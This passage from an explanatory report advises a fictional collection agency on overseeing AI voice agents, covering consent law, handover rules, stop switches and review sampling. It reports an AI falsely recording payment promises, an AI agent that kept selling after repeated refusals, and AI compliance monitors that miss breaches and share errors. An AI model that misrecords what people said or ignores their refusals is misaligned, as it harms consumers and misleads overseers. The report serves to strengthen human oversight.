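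The first experiment relied on the lender's rule for assigning callers. The lender permanently assigned AI to nearly all debts with up to 300 yuan (about $42) of principal left, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day past due. Someone who owes 299 yuan is probably much like someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the threshold should come from the difference in callers. This method is called *regression discontinuity*.

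Choi and colleagues measured repayments as a share of the original overdue amount, counting later payments slightly less. When debts were one month past due, AI had collected 9 percentage points less than human callers. After a year the gap was still about 5 points, and it was larger for borrowers with poor credit scores.

Different tactics may explain part of this gap. In the first 25 days, human callers phoned two to four times as often as the AI. After the fifth day, they also made more calls to borrowers' "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues. A US collector generally can't discuss a consumer's debt with either.

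The second experiment was a randomised trial on borrowers with larger debts who were late for the second time. Each month the lender chose 10% of these cases at random and split them in half. Human callers handled one half throughout. In the other half, AI made the calls from day two to day five, and human callers took over on day six.

| Days past due | How far the AI-first group was behind, in percentage points |
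|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.7 |

The switch to human callers closed most of the gap within days, but a shortfall of about 1% remained a year later. Borrowers who first heard from AI were also more likely to miss later instalments. Among those who heard only from people, 60% missed the next instalment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in the AI-first group. The difference was still 1.3 percentage points for the twelfth instalment.

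The first conversations may explain why. The AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter, after adjusting for the time of day. Borrowers who talked to AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment and 18 points less likely to pay that day. Those who did promise were also less likely to pay as promised than borrowers who had promised a person. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. They found that the longer time between the AI's calls explained only 1.7 points of the first-day gap of nearly 9 points.

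The researchers also asked whether any weak first contact does lasting damage. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend, or from an inexperienced person, soon caught up with the rest. This suggests that the lasting damage is specific to AI, but they are cautious because even the weaker human callers were much more effective than the AI.

These results give lenders a reason not to let AI handle an account without people. Even after the researchers subtracted callers' salaries, AI was less cost-effective than people except on smaller debts, where the two were about equal. The calculation excluded the costs of developing the AI and of recruiting and training people.

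The experiments provide much less evidence about protecting consumers, because they measured how much money was collected, not how often callers gave wrong balances or missed signs of hardship. A caller who collects more may be pressing harder. The experiments also switched callers between days, and a takeover during a call may work differently.

For one check in the study, a research assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had labelled as promises to pay and found no promise in 16 of them. At Larkfield, the next collector to open a mislabelled file might accuse a consumer of breaking a promise she never made.

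A voice agent built on a current language model should handle unexpected replies better, so the gap may now be smaller. But better speech may not be enough. When the lender upgraded its AI in 2021, the AI collected 3 points more in the first five days. Human callers then collected 3 points less from the harder cases that remained, so the total hardly changed.

### Zoey and its human colleagues

Nutun, a South African collections company with British and American clients, introduced a newer system called Zoey in June 2026. According to *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector* (Mzekandaba, 2026), Zoey verifies the customer's identity, negotiates a payment arrangement and can conclude it with no employee on the line. It passes complex arrangements to a person, along with a summary so the customer doesn't have to repeat anything. As of September, Nutun planned to launch Zoey in the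 UK in November and in the US around February 2027.

Hans Zachar, Nutun's technology chief and next chief executive, claims that people and AI working together have achieved collection outcomes 20% to 50% better than either alone. This may be true, but Mzekandaba gives no supporting figures and doesn't say which outcomes the claim covers. Zachar also says that people handle the complex conversations and AI handles the simplest. If so, people and AI deal with different customers, and a simple comparison of their results would mean little.

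Stephen de Blanche, who runs Nutun's operations, says customers often feel more comfortable making a promise to Zoey because it is less embarrassing. The Chinese borrowers were less likely to make promises to AI and less likely to keep them. Zoey is a different system in a different country, so both could be right, but a prospective client should ask Nutun how often customers keep their promises to Zoey.

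The handover summary is a good idea, but it can omit a dispute. At Larkfield, the collector who takes a transferred call should see the consumer's last few sentences next to the summary, and should ask her what she wants to sort out even if that seems clear from the summary.

Mzekandaba reports that Zoey predicts how much a customer can afford and adjusts its tone and approach accordingly. An agency could use these features, like DebtBench's ratings of emotional resilience, to support people or to pressure them. It should therefore check whether the plans customers accept after a firm approach are as affordable as those they accept after a gentle one.

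### Consent to an artificial voice

Larkfield needs a person's consent before its agent can call their mobile phone. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", a separate rule from the one on automatic diallers, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Facebook v. Duguid*. In February 2024 the FCC, the federal communications regulator, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) quotes the ruling as covering "current AI technologies that generate human voices". The law firm Troutman adds that callers need prior express consent except in an emergency or where an exemption applies. If Larkfield's agent made 400 calls without consent, the claims could reach $200,000, or $600,000 if the violations were wilful.

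The FCC's position had not changed by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI Robocalls, TCPA, and Texas Converge in Class Action*. But courts have had more freedom to reject it since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin v. McKesson*. NCLC, a nonprofit that specialises in consumer law, says that an FCC order now has only persuasive authority in a federal district court.

Some judges have used that freedom on other parts of the Act. Mondaq's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) describes a July decision in Missouri that text messages are not "telephone calls" under the do-not-call rules. JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls* covers a March decision in Maryland that rejected the FCC's written-consent requirement for telemarketing calls. Neither case was about AI voices. Troutman expects challenges to the 2024 ruling too. But a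 collection agency would be unwise to count on winning one, because a computer-generated voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial" so well.

A debt collector can face a trial over this rule even if it denies using such a voice. National Law Review's *PRERECORDED PROBLEM* reports on *Cruz v. United Collection Bureau*, decided in California in October 2026. The collector showed that its equipment was not an automatic dialler, and produced evidence that it had not used prerecorded calls on the account. But Cruz testified that the calls had sounded identical, and the judge left a jury to decide whether they were prerecorded. Larkfield should therefore log whether a person or the agent spoke on each call, and keep the recording.

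A January 2026 decision suggests a way to get permission during the call. In *Howard v. RNC*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Act restricts only artificial voices that begin a call. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *What Does It Mean to Make a Voice Call* (2026) explains that under the majority's reasoning, a live caller may ask for permission to play a recording. By analogy, a Larkfield collector could greet the consumer, ask whether she would talk to an AI agent, and transfer the call if she agreed. Unlike the clicker agents of the 2010s, the collector would give her a real choice. But the case was about a video in a text message, and a dissenting judge accused the majority of rewriting the statute, so another court might not accept the analogy.

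The restriction covers calls that a company makes, so a voice agent that only answers calls from consumers carries much less risk under this Act.

### From the dialling list to the first sentence

Consent is one of several things Larkfield's software should check just before each call. The others are whether the balance is still open in the creditor's own system, whether anyone has paused the account, and whether the call would break the limits on hours and frequency. If a check fails, or the creditor's system is down, the agent should not dial. The first check would probably have been enough to stop the call to Ben.

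Checks can find only what someone has recorded. Legal 500's *ONE PRONG DOWN, ONE MORE TO GO* (2026) reports that Cruz's lawyer had mailed a letter withdrawing consent, which the collector says it never received, so the calls continued. Calls can also continue if a letter arrives but sits unopened for three days. Larkfield should enter each morning's disputes and stop requests before the agent starts calling.

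When someone answers, the agent must confirm who they are before it mentions the debt. Instructing the language model to do this is not a strong enough safeguard. In the Thai system, the agent could not look up the account until the person had confirmed their name, and Larkfield can lock the balance in the same way. A name alone won't distinguish a father from a son who shares it, so the agent needs a second detail, such as a year of birth. Some people will sensibly refuse to give personal details to a machine that has called them. The agent should then offer them a number they can check and call back, still without mentioning a debt.

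The agent should also say in its first sentence that it is an AI system. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people this. In the US, an agent that claimed to be human when a consumer asked would probably be making a deceptive statement under the FDCPA.

Companies have a commercial reason to delay telling consumers that they are talking to an AI. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and others in which the success rate of an AI caller offering loan renewals fell by 80% when it disclosed this at the start. Early disclosure may also reduce promises to pay in debt collection. But a consumer should know that she is talking to an AI before she decides whether to mention an illness or agree to a payment plan.

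### When the agent should hand over

Larkfield can list most of the reasons for a transfer in advance.

| What the consumer says or does | What the agent does at once | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me talk to a person" | Transfers her without asking why | Next free collector |
| "I paid that", or "that isn't mine" | Stops asking for payment and pauses the account | Collector trained in disputes |
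| Mentions a lost job, an illness or a death | Stops negotiating and transfers her | Collector, with a team leader if needed |
| "Stop calling me", or a flat refusal to pay | Confirms that it has understood and ends the call | Collector, who reads her words before any further contact |
| Offers less than the limits allow | Records her offer and transfers her | Team leader |
| Gives two answers that the agent can't understand | Apologises and transfers her | Next free collector |
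| Says nothing | Ends the call and records that there was no answer | Analyst, if it keeps happening on one number |
| Says that she may harm herself | Alerts a team leader and stays on the line until he joins | Team leader, using the agency's crisis procedure |

A request to stop calling should not lead to a transfer, because the consumer would then have to refuse a second time. In the July class action that National Law Review describes, three law firms used AI voices to look for clients. The plaintiff alleges that she said "no" several times but the agent kept trying to sell her legal services. The court has not yet ruled.

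Separate software should monitor the transcript for these triggers, so that a transfer does not depend on the model that is negotiating. It should transfer the call even on fairly weak signs, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a collector's time. Larkfield can test the triggers by playing phrases from old recordings through a real phone line, with the accents and background noise that the Thai test lacked.

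Each trigger should also alert a team leader, who can read the last minute of the transcript and press a button to take over if the agent carries on. The agent must then stop talking immediately. It helps if it first tells the consumer that a person is joining, because a new voice mid-sentence would alarm most people.

### How long should she wait?

A transfer does not help a consumer who waits 20 minutes in a queue and gives up. Larkfield could aim to connect 95% of transfers to a collector within 30 seconds. Suppose 20 of the agent's 100 conversations an hour need a person, and each takes a collector six minutes. That is two hours of work every hour, so Larkfield would need more than two collectors. Transfers arrive in clusters, and two collectors would have no slack to catch up, so the queue would keep growing.

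Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, gives the expected waits if transfers arrive at random and nobody hangs up. About 41% of consumers would wait longer than 30 seconds with three collectors, 15% with four, and just under 5% with five. Larkfield therefore needs five, each of whom would spend only about 40% of the time on transferred calls. They could use the rest for work they can drop at once, such as tidying account records, but not for checking dispute letters.

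The agent's dialing rate should depend on how many collectors are free. If two of the five are off sick, the software should place fewer calls. A consumer who is still waiting after 30 seconds should be able to choose a time for a person to call her back, and the agent must not resume asking for money in the meantime. Under Regulation F, the callback doesn't count towards the limit on call frequency if the consumer agreed to it within the past seven days.

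### The stop switch

When a fault affects every call, a person has to stop the agent altogether. At 100 conversations an hour, a file of wrong balances could affect 25 consumers in 15 minutes. A large operator would reach that number much sooner. Futurism reports that the start-up Altur places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month with AI agents. That would be roughly 6,400 calls an hour if Altur spread them evenly over 13 hours a day.

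Larkfield needs to be able to stop one call, all calls for one creditor, or the whole agent. Every team leader should be allowed to do this without asking the manager whose recovery figures will fall. Restarting should require the compliance officer's agreement. The stop controls should work without the vendor's help, because its support desk may be closed when the agent is calling on a Saturday morning.

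Stopping new calls is easy, but the agency also has to decide what happens to the five consumers already on the line. Cutting them off would be rude and might leave a payment half finished, so the agent should cancel any payment they haven't confirmed, apologise and transfer them. Larkfield should rehearse the shutdown every few months, because an untested switch may stop the dialling but not the text messages.

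The software can also stop calls automatically. If three consumers in an hour say they have already paid the same creditor, the problem is probably in that creditor's file. Calls for that creditor should then stop until a person has checked the file.

### Calls that end early

The most informative recordings are of calls that the agent transferred or the consumer abandoned. After each transfer, the collector can record in one click whether it came too late, at the right time or for no good reason. Analysts can then listen to the calls that were transferred too late to find out what the agent missed. If most of them contain the same phrase, making that phrase trigger a transfer may fix the problem.

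Abandoned calls take more work to review because the consumer is no longer on the line to answer questions. The agency can learn little from a very early hang-up. In the Chinese trial, borrowers were about equally likely to be off the phone within ten seconds whether a person or AI had called. Hang-ups are more worrying when they come after the consumer has asked for a person or disputed the debt, or after the agent has asked for payment a third time. If Ben had lost patience and hung up, his call would have been one of these, although the agency's system might have recorded it as an ordinary refusal.

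Analysts should therefore choose these calls using the transcripts rather than the agent's own outcome codes, which may be wrong. They also need to check some calls that the agent recorded as successes, since these include any where it recorded a promise the consumer never made. The number to check depends on the agency's call volume and how rare an error it wants to find. When a consumer asked for a person and never reached one, a collector should read the transcript and contact her if she is still willing to talk.

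## How much should be checked, and at what cost?

Larkfield's four quality assurance analysts can listen to 112 of the agency's 2,000 calls a day, and fewer when they also review emails, chats and voice agent transcripts. The review grid shows what kind of review each use needs, but not how many outputs to sample or when a check costs more than it is worth. People who sell to collectors give very different answers to those two questions.

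### Everything, almost nothing, or it depends

Genov, in *The 3 Non-Negotiables of AI in Collections Compliance*, writes that "a trained human must initiate or approve every outbound action". He reasons that an agency remains accountable for whatever its tools do. He works for Cloudstaff, which supplies outsourced collections staff and would benefit from a rule that requires more people. At 5,000 emails, texts and calls a day and two minutes to approve each, Larkfield would need 24 full-time reviewers. Genov presumably doesn't count a chatbot's reply as an outbound action, because he also recommends chatbots that answer common questions instantly, which they couldn't do if an employee had to approve each answer.

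FICO's *The Empathy Paradox in Collections* takes nearly the opposite view, that "only 3–5% of accounts require human intervention". FICO bases this figure on results from clients of the platform it sells, and doesn't explain who judged that an account needed a person. It concludes that the other 95% or so of customers found a workable solution, but a consumer who pays a balance she doesn't owe without disputing it would also count as needing no intervention. FICO adds that 88% of customers who enter the first stage of collections resolve the debt before it escalates. Many of them would have paid after any reminder, so an agency with older debts will probably need people more often.

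John McNamara's position lies between these two. He wants the frequency of review "calibrated to the level of risk", as National Law Review puts it. He works for a vendor whose AI tools would be harder to sell if an employee had to approve everything they produced. His position is the most sensible of the three, but a manager can't use it to work out how often to review.

### When a check pays for itself

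A simple rule helps. An agency should check every output when

p × c × L > r

Here p is the share of outputs that contain an error, c is the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, L is the loss avoided by catching one error, and r is the cost of one check. The left-hand side is the average value of a check. The figures below are invented.

| | Call summaries | Dispute replies |
|---|---|---|
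| Error rate (p) | 3% | 2% |
| Catch rate (c) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss avoided per caught error (L) | $5 | $500 |
| Value of one check (p × c × L) | $0.09 | $6 |
| Cost of one check (r) | $1 | $1 |

Call summaries have more errors, but checking a dispute reply is worth nearly 70 times as much because its errors are much more serious.

The rule adapts an older one from manufacturing. Baudin (2017) describes a "tipping point" that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986: the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective items is higher than this ratio, a factory should inspect every item. Otherwise, it should inspect none. Larkfield's version adds the catch rate because reviewers miss some errors.

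The $5 error cost used for call summaries covers only ordinary slips, such as the wrong payday, so the result doesn't conflict with the review grid, which requires a collector to approve every note. If one wrong note in 20 omits a dispute or a request to stop calling, these omissions occur in 0.15% of notes. If each one costs $500, checking for them is worth 45 cents a call. The four questions that a collector answers before saving a note take 20 seconds, or about 17 cents at $30 an hour. Larkfield should therefore keep the four questions on every call, but nobody needs to reread the whole note.

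The catch rate also depends on how much is spent on each review. At $30 an hour, a dollar buys two minutes, which is hardly enough to compare a dispute reply with a year of card statements. If a two-minute read catches only 10% of errors, it is worth $1, the same as its cost. A 15-minute check against the statements costs $7.50 but is worth $9 if it catches 90% of errors. These times are plausible. In the CFPB's *Study of third-party debt collection operations* (2016), collection firms most often said that resolving a dispute took staff 15 to 30 minutes, although that includes more than checking a letter.

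Reviewers can also make a correct reply worse. If they spoil one correct reply in 200, at a cost of $200 each time, the average check is worth about $1 less.

An agency can sometimes review a set of outputs once instead of reviewing each output, as with the catalogue of approved sentences that Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues used in Thailand. If reading such a catalogue costs Larkfield $200 and the agent holds 20,000 conversations before the next revision, the review costs one cent per conversation. Larkfield would still need to check the agent's timing in a sample of recordings.

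### Whose loss counts

L has to include the consumer's loss as well as the agency's. Suppose one in 100 consumers who receive a wrong dispute reply sues, and each lawsuit costs Larkfield $5,000 in damages and legal fees. The agency's expected loss is $50 per wrong reply, which makes a check worth only 60 cents to Larkfield, so it would stop checking. The other $450 of the loss falls on consumers who pay money they don't owe or spend days trying to correct the record. The agency may even profit from the error, since it keeps a share of what they pay.

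The manager can decide whether to check dispute replies even though nobody can put an exact price on a missed rent payment or a month of worry. If 2% of replies are wrong, a check catches 60% of errors, and each check costs $1, then checking breaks even when a wrong reply does about $83 of harm on average. The actual average is almost certainly higher, and she should check even if the harm seems close to $83.

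The rule applies only to checks that neither the law nor a client's contract requires. If the error rate in lawsuit files fell to one in 100,000, the attorney's review might cost more than it saved, but she would still have to do it. Colorado's review on request is also mandatory. An agency should not use the rule to decide how many legal violations to accept. If a memo accepted 40 unlawful letters a month because they cost less than a reviewer, the agency would find it very hard to present the next one as a bona fide error.

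### How many outputs to sample

Even when checking everything isn't worthwhile, the agency needs to know the error rate to apply the rule. It can measure that rate by checking a sample.

If a reviewer checks one output at random, the chance that she finds an error is p × c, the chance that there is one multiplied by the chance that she catches it. The chance that she finds nothing in n outputs is (1 − pc)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is

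1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ

A reviewer who checks a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the error rate is 1% and she misses nothing. If she catches 60% of errors, the chance falls to 84%.

Bank examiners use the same mathematics without the catch rate. *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) is a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The examiner chooses a confidence level and a tolerance rate, which is the error rate she wants to show the bank does not exceed. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%, she needs to check 299 items and find no errors. The formula assumes that she would recognise every error. The right-hand column below shows how many more items Larkfield needs if its reviewers catch 60% of errors.

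| Tolerance rate | Sample if reviewers miss nothing | Sample if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 3% | 99 | 165 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 10% | 29 | 49 |

The required sample doesn't grow with the number of outputs, as long as that number is large, so a rule such as "check 5% of everything" is a poor way to set it. The rule would select 100 of Larkfield's daily calls but only 10 of 200 settlement offers in a month, which is far too few. Call centres often follow such a rule. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) describes manual review as typically covering less than 5% of interactions.

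The handbook tells examiners to set a lower tolerance for errors where they could do customers more harm, and not to change it once they have picked the items. Otherwise, someone who finds two errors could then decide that two are acceptable. If Larkfield wants separate conclusions about hospital bills and card debts, it needs a full sample of each.

### Random, targeted and post-update samples

Only a random sample can be used to estimate an error rate. A targeted sample, which the OCC calls judgmental, concentrates on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose Larkfield's analysts listen to 50 calls that consumers abandoned after asking for a person, and find mistakes in 20. The analysts would learn a lot about those failures, but they couldn't conclude that 40% of all calls contain mistakes. Random samples, however, usually miss rare errors. A random sample of 300 calls has only about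 a 3% chance of including an error that occurs once in 10,000 calls, so the agency has to rely on targeted samples and fixed limits for rare and serious errors.

A post-update sample is a random sample of outputs from the new version alone. In one OCC example, a bank changed its controls six months ago, so the examiners sample only loans made since then. If Larkfield mixed outputs from before and after a vendor's update, 250 good notes from the old version could hide a fault in the new one.

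After an update, checking 300 notes against recordings at 15 minutes each would take all four analysts nearly three days. The new version would write more than 5,000 further notes in that time, so Larkfield should start the update on one team's calls and extend it to the others once the sample is clean.

### AI that screens every call

Compliance monitoring software seems to make sampling unnecessary. Sedric's *AI in Debt Collection Compliance* contrasts teams that sampled 1–2% of calls with operations that now monitor 100% in real time. In IBM's *Ensuring call-center compliance to mitigate risk*, the chief executive of a client says the company went "from 2% to 100% monitoring" and soon saw fewer legal claims. Sedric and IBM both sell the technology. Automated call monitoring also predates language models. In the CFPB study, based on 2015 data, 17 of 58 collection firms used speech analytics,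 which could search recordings for words such as "dispute".

A firm can monitor every call and still miss breaches. According to JD Supra, CFPB examiners found agents who kept talking after consumers said it was a bad time, and firms that kept using a channel after consumers asked them to stop. To find these breaches, monitoring software has to interpret what the consumer said and detect that the agent didn't act on it, not just check that the agent read the script.

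*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this kind of task, using 318 generated customer service conversations about airlines, healthcare and insurance, with breaches of the company's rules planted in them. GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the breaches, depending on the subject. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, flagged 91% to 95%, but it judged every turn correctly in only about half of the conversations. GPT-5 tended to flag agents who had complied, for instance by demanding exact wording where the rules allowed a paraphrase. It also tended to excuse actual breaches, and sometimes accepted an agent who kept talking instead of transferring the customer to a person.

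These percentages don't carry over directly to debt collection. The researchers, some of them from the contact-centre vendor Cresta, deliberately kept breaches that another AI judge had missed, so ordinary breaches may be easier to find. Newer models may also do better. But the conversations were clean text, without the errors that come from transcribing real phone calls.

A buyer should also be wary of claims that a screening tool agrees with human reviewers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that research on AI judges usually measures whether they rank answers as people do, and seldom measures what they miss. If 2% of calls contain a breach, software that never flags anything agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time while missing every breach.

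### The calls that nobody flagged

Suppose 40 of Larkfield's 2,000 daily calls contain a breach. The software flags 32 of them, or 80%, along with 59 harmless calls. The analysts listen to all 91, which leaves them time for 21 more. They should pick those at random from the 1,909 calls that the software did not flag, which include the other eight breaches.

The 21 unflagged calls checked each day can indicate that the software is missing more breaches, though a busy manager will want to drop them because they are nearly always fine. In a month of 21 working days, the analysts would hear about 440 of these calls and find perhaps two breaches. Suppose an update halves the software's detection rate to 40%. The analysts would then confirm 16 breaches a day among the flagged calls instead of 32, and the manager could mistake the fall in the monthly report for better work by the collectors. In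 the unflagged sample, however, breaches would rise from about two a month to five or six. That isn't proof of a fault, but it is a good reason to test the software, which the manager wouldn't have from the flagged calls alone.

A statistical correction can't replace the sample. *Catching One in Five* mentions the 1978 Rogan–Gladen estimator, which recovers a true rate from an imperfect test. It subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of calls flagged, then divides by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. At Larkfield that gives (4.5% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%), or about 2%, which is correct. After the update, the same formula with the old 80% would give about 1%. The agency would need to know that the detection rate had changed, which it can learn only by checking calls the software passed.

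Lawyers have the same problem when software picks out relevant documents for a court case. They use an *elusion test*, in which people read a random sample of the documents the software discarded. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, says this test is becoming the industry's preferred approach. Courts sometimes require it. In a dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius, a January 2023 order told Deal Genius to test the documents that its search terms had not matched, according to a ruling reproduced by FindLaw.

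An elusion test can make the software look better than it is. At Larkfield, only 0.4% of unflagged calls contain a breach, but those calls account for one in five of all breaches. Larkfield should report both figures. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the documents the software discards can overstate how much it finds, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. Larkfield can also mix flagged and unflagged calls in one queue, without labels, so that analysts listen to both with the same care.

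### Can a second AI check the first?

Larkfield might try to save more time by having another model check the calls that the first one passed. This works well if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the call summary tool misses 10 of 1,000 disputes, and a second model normally misses one dispute in five. About two disputes get past both if their errors are unrelated, but six do if the second model misses 60% of the disputes that the first one missed.

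Different AI models tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

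Adding more models helps less than one would expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Ten such judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones under the standard formula for correlated votes, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation), where k is the number of judges. Adding a different type of model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for making judgements tended to be wrong in the same places.

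None of these studies used collection calls, so the size of the effect at Larkfield is unknown. Another reason to expect the effect there is that both models would probably work from the same transcript. If the transcription software turns "I don't owe this" into "I do owe this", neither model can detect the error. A useful second check therefore needs different evidence, such as the audio, the creditor's payment record or a complaint from the consumer, even if the second model comes from another vendor.

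### Routing by the value of the account

Some agencies decide which accounts get a person's attention before first contact. Bill Gosling Outsourcing (BGO) scores each account and sends it down one of two paths. People handle all contact on higher-scoring accounts, with help from AI. On lower-scoring accounts, AI handles the calls, texts and chats, and people take over when they see a "red-flag or green-flag" signal. BGO sells both services. It lists balance, account type, history and credit score as routing factors and, for the AI path, a measure of how long bills go unpaid.

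This makes commercial sense because an hour of a collector's time recovers more on a $4,000 debt than on a $200 one. In the Chinese experiments, human callers were clearly more cost-effective than AI only on larger debts. An error in the balance can also be larger on a larger account.

But a consumer can have a lot at stake even when the balance is small. The CFPB study gives typical balances of $75 to $1,000 for medical debts and $3,000 to $5,000 for credit cards. If Larkfield routed by balance, its collectors would mostly talk to card customers and the AI would get the hospital patients. Some of those patients are still ill, and many will dispute the debt over insurance, as in the study's example, "my insurance should have paid for that".

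Routing by balance and credit score could send human collectors to the wrong people, as two invented consumers show. Marcus owes $4,800 on a card, has a steady job and wants to pay when his bonus arrives. Dolores has a poor credit score and a $280 hospital bill that her insurer should have covered, and she can't pay both that bill and her electricity bill. Marcus would probably get a human collector, though a payment page would serve him just as well. Dolores would get one only if the AI noticed that she needed a person. BGO says it also considers complexity and risk, but it doesn't explain how or define its flags.

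FICO describes a rule more closely tied to consumer harm, in which its system sends customers in real distress to hardship programmes or human agents. However, the system identifies these customers before any conversation, from their payment history, how long they have held the account and how past arrangements turned out. That information would not show that Dolores's insurer had made a mistake.

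Larkfield should route accounts by need first. An account with a dispute, a hardship report or a doubtful balance should go to a person whatever the amount owed, and the agency can route the rest by balance. It can test any vendor's routing by having someone read 200 accounts from each path and count those with a dispute or signs of hardship. If the AI path has twice as many, the routing is assigning staff to the wrong accounts.

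### Where the saved time goes

Suppose Larkfield's analysts spend five hours a day reading 150 routine emails and chat answers. If 0.5% of these contain an error, analysts catch 60% of the errors, and each missed error loses $5, then each check saves an average of 1.5 cents. Reading 15 a day instead of 150 would free four and a half hours and add about $2 a day in expected losses. The analysts would still read more than 300 a month, enough to notice if a tool has started to go wrong.

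Larkfield also receives 27 written disputes a day, and the staff who check the draft replies have five minutes for each. The freed time gives them another ten minutes per reply, which is enough to open the card statements. If that raises the catch rate from 30% to 90%, each check prevents an average of $9 of harm instead of $3, and Larkfield prevents about $160 more harm a day with the same staff hours.

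This works only if the analysts know how to check a dispute, which may take some weeks of training, and if the time saved actually goes to checking disputes. Genov claims that many collectors save at least two hours a day by automating manual tasks. An agency can easily use up that time by raising call targets or leaving vacancies unfilled. Before the old checks stop, the compliance officer should therefore agree on how the saved time will be used.

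### When to tighten or loosen review

A tool's error rate changes, so the amount of checking has to change too. It should take little evidence to increase checking and a lot to reduce it, because a tool with a 1% error rate can easily look perfect for a while. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, there is a 70% chance that they will find nothing wrong in 60 of its outputs.

| Evidence | Change in review |
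|---|---|
| One serious error reaches a consumer, such as an ignored dispute | Approval before release for that function, the same day, until someone has found the cause |
| A random sample shows more errors than the tolerance allows | One level stricter, and a targeted sample to find the pattern |
| A vendor update, a new creditor or a new type of debt | A new random sample before full use |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | More time or better evidence for reviewers, and a larger sample in the meantime |
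| Complaints about one type of error rise | A targeted sample of that type within a week |
| A full-sized random sample with no errors, no related complaints and a steady catch rate for three months | One level lighter, if the law and the client's contract allow it |

A low override rate is not on the list of reasons to loosen, since reviewers who have stopped reading produce one too.

Review could keep getting stricter, because every tool eventually makes a serious mistake, and after a few years an agency could be approving everything by hand. The OCC handbook tells examiners to look for the root cause of the errors they find and to check whether seemingly separate errors share a cause. If Larkfield traces an ignored dispute to a missing trigger phrase and adds the phrase, a clean sample should be enough to return the function to its earlier level of review. A single minor error in a sample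 of 300 shouldn't change that level.

Checking each reply can become less valuable as the tool improves. Suppose the vendor reduces the dispute tool's error rate from 2% to 0.5%. Because people notice rare errors less often, the catch rate may also fall, say from 0.6 to 0.4. A check that was worth $6 is then worth $1, although each remaining error does as much harm as before. It may then be better for the reviewer to read only the replies that involve a large balance, missing documents or a consumer in hardship, plus a random sample of the rest. The compliance officer should make that decision, not the manager whose budget would benefit. She should also record the sample, the catch rate and when she will recheck the figures.
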